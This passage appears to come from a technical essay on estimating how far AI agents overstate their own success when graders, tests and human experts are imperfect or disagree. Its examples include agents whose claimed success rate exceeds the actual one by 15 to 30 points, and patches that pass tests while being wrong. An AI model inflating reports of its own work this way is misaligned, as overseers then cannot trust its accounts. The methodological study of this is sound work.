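Evaluators can also put prior beliefs about the judges' accuracy into the model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when ranking language models without trusted labels. They varied how strongly they assumed the judges were accurate and checked whether the rankings changed. The rankings were stable on some datasets, such as a set of difficult science questions, but changed on others, including a set of competition maths problems.

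A self-assessment gap depends more on these assumptions than a ranking does, because a judge that is equally lenient to every agent can distort every gap without changing the ranking. With priors, part of the answer comes from the evaluator rather than the data, so a single estimate is misleading unless it is reported with results under other reasonable assumptions.

### Reporting a range

Chen and colleagues prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that we can't learn anything about the success rate from graders' verdicts without any assumptions about how accurate the graders are or how their errors are related. Every pattern of verdicts could be just as common among successes as among failures, in which case any success rate from 0% to 100% would fit the data perfectly. Adding graders or asking them more questions doesn't rule this out. Neither does assuming that successes receive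 at least as many passes as failures, because they could receive the same number.

Chen and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, a method that always gives a valid 95% confidence interval must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. Any narrower interval depends on an assumption, such as independence.

The assumption can be much weaker than independence. In the example of the agent and the judge with the same blind spots, suppose the evaluator assumes that grader B errs independently of both, and that judge A and the agent err independently on successful tasks but may share any number of mistakes on failed ones. The success rate is then between 53% and 68%. The upper end is the original estimate, which assumes no shared mistakes. At the lower end, grader B never fails good work. The agent's claimed success rate is therefore 15 to 30 points higher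 than its actual one. This range contains the true gap of 23 points and shows that the agent was overconfident.

Ameur and colleagues describe a more general approach. The evaluator sets a limit on how far shared errors could move the covariances from the values that independence predicts, and reports every success rate possible within that limit. In one simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5% and the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2%. A limit large enough to cover the actual dependence gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. Halving the limit gave a range from 45.7% to 54.7%, which also happened to contain the true value.

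Ameur and colleagues say the limit on dependence between the judges must come from human labels, separate experiments or a range chosen in advance. It can't come from the same three judges' verdicts, because those fit the independence model whether or not it is true. If none of these sources is available, they recommend showing how the estimate changes as the assumed dependence grows, and not claiming that one agent is better than another.

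Chen and colleagues instead use the limits on each judge's accuracy described earlier. They applied these limits to 1,000 AI responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 had each labelled. Experts had classed 65% of the responses as toxic. Using each model's measured sensitivity and specificity as lower limits, they estimated that 50–71% were toxic. Allowing for uncertainty in those measurements widened the range to 47–74%.

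GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models, and its labels alone gave the same range as all three models' labels together. The other two didn't narrow the range because their agreement with GPT-4 is not extra evidence without an assumption about how the models' errors are related. Keeping only the number of models that called each response toxic, and not which ones, widened the first range to 35–73%. Evaluators who use a panel should therefore save each judge's verdict separately.

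All of these ranges depend on knowledge from outside the panel, and human labels are usually the most reliable source. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more closely related. Checking a random 10% of the runs kept the average error between 0.6 and 1.0 points throughout.

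## What counts as the truth when expert graders disagree?

Every correction so far assumes that the agent either succeeded or failed at each task, and that careful experts could establish which if they had time. This assumption can be wrong when the agent's claim and the grade concern different things, when the agent completed only part of the task, or when competent people disagree about what counts as success.

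### Claims and grades that answer different questions

Suppose an agent repairs a crash and reports that the bug is fixed. The hidden tests check one input that used to cause the crash, and the patch passes. The project's maintainer then declines the patch because it duplicates a function the project already has. All three verdicts can be right, since the bug is gone, the tested behaviour is correct and the patch isn't fit to merge. A grader makes an error when it gives the wrong answer to the question it is meant to answer. Here the three verdicts answer different questions, so a more accurate grader wouldn't remove the disagreement.

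METR compared the SWE-bench Verified tests with the judgment of human maintainers. Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told which patches came from an AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real fault. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check.

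On average, the share of patches the maintainers would merge was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. For the same work and claims, an agent's self-assessment gap would therefore be 35 points larger with the maintainers as graders. METR's headline figure is 24 points because METR scales the results to account for the maintainers accepting only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged. That adjustment makes sense for comparing agents with people, but the unadjusted results are the right ones to use when an agent is asked how likely a maintainer is to merge its patch. For example, an agent whose patches were as good as the human ones should answer 68%.

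AI reviewers can face the same mismatch. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review 90 patches for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the original tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues had written. For 32 of these, the task description may not require the behaviour that the failed test checks. A reviewer who judged every patch perfectly against the description might therefore accept all 32 and appear to miss 58% of the wrong patches, more than the 45% that Claude Opus 5.5 missed at its high effort setting.

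Without those 32 patches, the study no longer supported its finding that more effort helps a reviewer catch wrong patches, perhaps partly because only 23 wrong patches were left. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers, but this result weakens their own headline finding. OpenAI explains that such tests are common because developers wrote them to validate one particular change, not to set a standard that any correct solution would meet.

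An evaluator can remove the mismatch by asking the agent to predict the grade itself. "How likely is it that you fixed the bug?" becomes "How likely is it that this patch will pass a hidden test suite written for the project's own fix?" For a human grader, the question could be "How likely is it that a maintainer who reviews this patch once will merge it without changes?" The request should name the grader, describe what the grader will see and state what counts as a pass. The agent then predicts G, which the evaluator observes, so the gap needs no correction for grader error.

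But the new question measures a different skill. An agent that knows its patch is bad but also knows the judge is lenient should give a high probability. An agent without access to the tests, like those Kaddour and colleagues studied, can judge whether its patch does what the description asks but can only guess what else the tests require.

It is therefore useful to ask the agent both how likely its patches are to do what the description asks and how likely they are to pass the tests. Suppose its answers average 80% for the first question and 60% for the second, and 55% of the patches pass. The agent has overestimated its pass rate by 5 points. Comparing the 80% with the pass rate would have given a gap of 25 points, but 20 of those come from the agent's belief that the tests reject more good patches than they pass bad ones. Only trusted labels can show whether that belief is correct.

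### Partly completed tasks

An agent may migrate nine of ten database tables, or fix a bug on one operating system but not another. A pass-or-fail grade requires a cut-off for such partial successes, and the self-assessment gap depends on where that cut-off is. METR also asked its maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way there, although they would have merged only 68% of them. If an AI patch counts as a success when it is rated at least 80% of the way there, rather than when a maintainer would merge it, the average success rate rises by 11 points and any self-assessment gap falls by 11 points.

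Partial success causes a less visible problem for latent class models, which sort tasks into two groups. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks, partly completes 30% and fails 30%. Three graders each pass 90% of the completed tasks, 60% of the partly completed ones and 10% of the failures, and their verdicts are independent within each of these three outcomes. On average, the agent states a 70% probability of success.

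| | If only complete tasks count | If partial tasks count too | Two-group model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 70% | 61% |
| Each grader's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Each grader's specificity | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Self-assessment gap | +30 points | 0 | +9 points |

The model's estimate of 61% doesn't match either definition of success, yet the model fits the data exactly, as in the earlier examples with three verdicts. Even with four similar graders instead of three, an evaluator who knew they were all equally accurate would need about 400 tasks for a 50% chance of detecting the third group.

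Statisticians found the same weakness when they examined rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. Fitting a two-state model when there were really more states substantially biased the estimates of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and routine checks of fit could not reliably detect the extra states. Keddie (2024), in a doctoral thesis on diagnostic tests, points out that this work covered only models that assume independent errors. A two-state model that allows for dependence might do better, because an unrecognised middle group itself makes errors dependent. In the example, if only complete tasks count as successes, the graders tend to wrongly pass the same partly completed tasks.

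Keddie also reports the reply to this criticism, which is that researchers should keep using latent class models and state their assumptions clearly, because no other method is satisfactory when every available test is imperfect. This defence is weaker when evaluating AI agents, because an evaluator can often pay experts to check a random sample.

The experts can also score the share of the requirements that the agent met, and the agent can estimate that share. The gap is the agent's average estimate minus the average actual share. Prediction-powered inference still works, because it needs only the average difference between the grader's scores and the experts'. The Rogan-Gladen formula no longer applies, because sensitivity and specificity assume two outcomes. The corrected Brier score fails too, because it assumes that Y² equals Y. If the agent met half of the requirements, Y is 0.5 and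 Y² is 0.25.

### When competent people disagree

Two experienced editors can read the same summary with the same instructions and disagree about whether it is good enough, without either being wrong. A clearer request or a finer scale won't settle every such disagreement. Evaluators usually take the majority verdict as the truth.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that such disagreement makes calibration meaningless. They used a dataset of about 1,500 pairs of sentences, which its creators had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Baan and colleagues then considered an oracle that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes, so if 60 of the 100 people chose "follows", the oracle gives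 that answer a probability of 60%.

The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. Because people often disagreed, its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that matched the majority 74% of the time, had a better ECE of 0.14. To get a perfect score, the oracle would need 100% confidence in every answer, even on questions where people were divided.

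Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human judgements on each item. Their strictest measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two. For a pass-or-fail verdict, this is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the share of people who would pass the work. A model that reproduced the human distribution exactly would have a DistCE of zero. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the model made fewer very large errors but also matched people's judgements closely on fewer items.

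The argument is convincing against the majority vote, but it doesn't rule out ordinary calibration measures. The oracle's 60% is the correct probability that a randomly chosen person will choose the label, but it is too low as the probability that most people will. If we graded the oracle against one randomly chosen person per item instead of the majority, its ECE would be zero apart from chance. An evaluator can do the same for an agent by asking it how likely a randomly chosen expert is to approve its work, then having one randomly chosen expert review each task. One review per task is enough to estimate both the average gap and the calibration curve.

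One expert verdict per report isn't enough to estimate DistCE. Suppose every expert would approve half of an agent's reports, and 40% of experts would approve each of the others. An agent that states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but on every report its confidence is 30 points away from the share of experts who would approve, a DistCE of 0.3. Detecting this takes many verdicts per report. Even if the agent states 70% for a report that 70% of experts would approve, so that the true DistCE is zero, the measured value would average about 0.11 with ten experts and 0.04 with 100. Few evaluations of agents could afford that many. Baan and colleagues also acknowledge that real disagreement is difficult to tell from careless answers.

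### Verdicts that could reasonably go either way

A single person may also find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that it can make a good AI judge look bad.

Suppose experts consider 40 of an agent's 100 reports clearly acceptable, 20 clearly unacceptable and 40 defensible either way. When they have to choose, the experts fail the doubtful reports, while an AI judge passes them. The judge is right about every clear case, but its measured specificity is only 0.33 because it fails just 20 of the 60 reports that the experts failed. If the agent expected 70% of its reports to be accepted, it would look overconfident by 30 percentage points with the experts' grades and underconfident by 10 with the judge's, even though neither the experts nor the judge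 made a mistake about any report.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In the example, this would show that the acceptance rate is anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how we treat the doubtful reports. In their experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, judges chosen the usual way, based on forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with this approach.

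An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three reasons why people's ratings vary: they interpret the task differently, they make careless mistakes, and they have to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. It proves that even without careless mistakes, forced choices can't show which answers people found reasonable unless the form has a separate option for each combination of answers, such as "either verdict is defensible".

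A test on online comments shows how much can depend on this missing information. People had rated the comments as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". If none of the people who gave the last answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of them would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. The recorded ratings fit both assumptions, so we can't tell from them which model is the better judge.

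### What a latent class model calls success

In a latent class model, the choice of graders defines success, so the model only seems to avoid these disputes by not requiring a definition in advance. The model finds the two groups that best explain why the graders agree, and the evaluator then labels one of them "success".

Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *All that glitters is not gold*, illustrate this with tests for an intestinal roundworm. Suppose doctors want to know who carries egg-laying worms. The category that the model finds changes with the tests:

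| Tests in the model | What the model's category roughly means |
|---|---|
| Two egg counts on the same stool sample | Eggs in that sample |
| Two egg counts on separate samples | Eggs in the person's stool |
| Egg counts plus tests that also detect young worms | Worms in the intestine |
| An egg count, a test for worm proteins and an antibody test | Infection now or in the past |

An infected person's sample may contain no eggs. Two counts of that sample would both be negative, and the model would score them as correct. Both tests would therefore appear more sensitive than they are. Adding the antibody test makes the egg count look worse, because the model then scores the egg count as wrong when it misses infections that ended long ago.

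Denwood and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram with arrows from the condition of interest, through each intermediate stage, to each test result. The model's category is roughly the last stage that all the tests share. For a coding agent, the arrows might run from correct code to the agent's transcript, and then to the verdicts of three AI judges that read only the transcript. The last shared stage is the transcript, so the model measures whether the transcript looks successful. This is how a category like the "work that looks finished" described earlier can arise. Adding a judge that runs the code would create a separate path from the code to a verdict. But if only one judge runs the code, the category may still mostly reflect the verdicts of the other three, and removing some of those judges could bring it closer to correct code.

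### Tasks with checkable outcomes

Many agent tasks have an outcome that experts would agree on. A proof either passes a proof checker or doesn't, a calculation has one right answer, and a flight is either booked for the requested date or not. For these tasks, it is reasonable to assume one true outcome, and the earlier corrections apply unchanged. This holds only if the request determines in advance which results are acceptable and the check accepts any of them, however the agent got there. A rule about the agent's conduct adds the question of whether the agent followed it, which is partly why GPT-6 Sol and the database check disagreed in the customer-service test described earlier.

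Bug fixes involve both fact and judgement. Whether a program still crashes on a given input is a matter of fact, but the bug description often leaves open which other inputs the fix should handle, and maintainers differ on how the code should be written. Research summaries, designs and advice depend even more on judgement, although they contain facts that someone can check, such as whether a cited source exists. For mixed tasks, evaluators can ask the agent for separate probabilities that it met the checkable requirements and that a randomly chosen expert would approve the result. They can then compare the first probability with the graded results, correcting for grader error, and the second with the verdicts of randomly chosen experts, without treating either side of a disagreement as wrong.
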